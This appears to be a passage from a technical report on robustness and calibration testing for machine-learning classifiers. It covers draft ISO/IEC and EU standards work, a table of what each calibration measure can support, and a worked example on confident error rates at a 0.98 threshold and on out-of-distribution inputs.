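A draft ISO/IEC standard (2025) on statistical testing of neural network robustness addresses several of these problems. It would require developers to set thresholds for their robustness measures and justify them in writing. They would also have to test each part of the system's intended domain against its own threshold, and include meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones. Once the system is in use, they would have to regularly collect representative new data and retest the system against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is higher.

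The draft distinguishes robustness within the intended domain from OOD robustness. For a speech recogniser designed for the German of Germany, background noise falls within the domain, while Austrian German is OOD. A change in proportions can also count as OOD, such as when a system intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers receives 80% male speakers. By this definition, a rise in the share of a difficult group from 0.5% to 5% would itself be a reason to test again.

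ISO/IEC defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance, and performance as a quantitative measure of how well a system turns inputs into outputs. A developer could satisfy this definition by measuring accuracy alone. For a system that acts when its confidence exceeds a threshold, the confident error rate would be more suitable.

The European Defence Agency's guidance on reliability lists calibration separately from OOD testing. Its five items are performance on data like the training data, performance on data with some variation, the ability to identify OOD data, the quality of confidence estimates, and robustness to deliberately altered inputs. A low ECE on ordinary data addresses only the quality of confidence estimates, so a developer who follows the list cannot use it as evidence for the other four items.

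The EU's AI Act will depend partly on standards that are still being prepared, including specifications for accuracy and for robustness that the European Commission has requested. The German standards body DIN lists the accuracy standard on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page as a project that began on 4 August 2026. According to StandICT.eu's entry of the same name, the standard will contain requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector.

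ISO/IEC has marked for revision its technical specification *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022). The revision would be a good opportunity to require error counts at the threshold a system actually uses.

### Which claims each measure supports

The table lists the strongest claim an assessor can make from each kind of result, and what a developer should report so that others can check it.

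| Measure | What it can support | What it leaves open | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | Confidence matches accuracy on average for this test mix | Small groups, the location of errors, any other mix | Test mix, sample size, bins, direction of the gaps |
| ECE on a known shift | Confidence matches accuracy on average under that shift | Untested shifts, small groups within the split | Source and size of the split, accuracy on it |
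| Calibration within regions | No large gap in regions of a stated size | Failures smaller than a region or spread across several | Definition of the regions, minimum size, gap expected by chance |
| Confident error rate, false trust | A limit on wrong automatic actions at one threshold | Other thresholds and mixes, the harm per error | Threshold, denominator, error count with bounds, label checks |
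| Log score, calibrated size ratio | Evidence of too many errors near certainty | The number of errors, failures offset by underconfidence | Cap on confidence, variation expected by chance, error count |
| AUROC, AURC | Right answers usually rank above wrong ones | Whether a threshold will work in a new setting | Coverage and selective risk at the chosen threshold |
| Search for errors | Proof that a failure exists, if the search finds one | Its frequency in use, failures the search missed | Search method and effort, success rate on planted failures |

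For the worked example, a useful assessment would start with the error rate at or above the 0.98 confidence threshold. Of 6,050 such answers, 140 were wrong, or 2.3%, with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 2.7%. The confidences imply an error rate of 2.0%, so this result alone would give little cause for concern. The assessor should then report that the classifier got all 50 OOD inputs wrong, so its error rate on such inputs is above 94% at 95% confidence. On the ordinary inputs above the threshold, the error rate was only 1.5%.

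If the developer can recognise the OOD inputs, a person should handle them, and the system can act on the rest if a 1.5% error rate is acceptable. If the developer cannot recognise them, whether to let the system act on its own depends on whether users can tolerate 5,000 such errors per million inputs, and on how quickly someone would notice a rise in that number.
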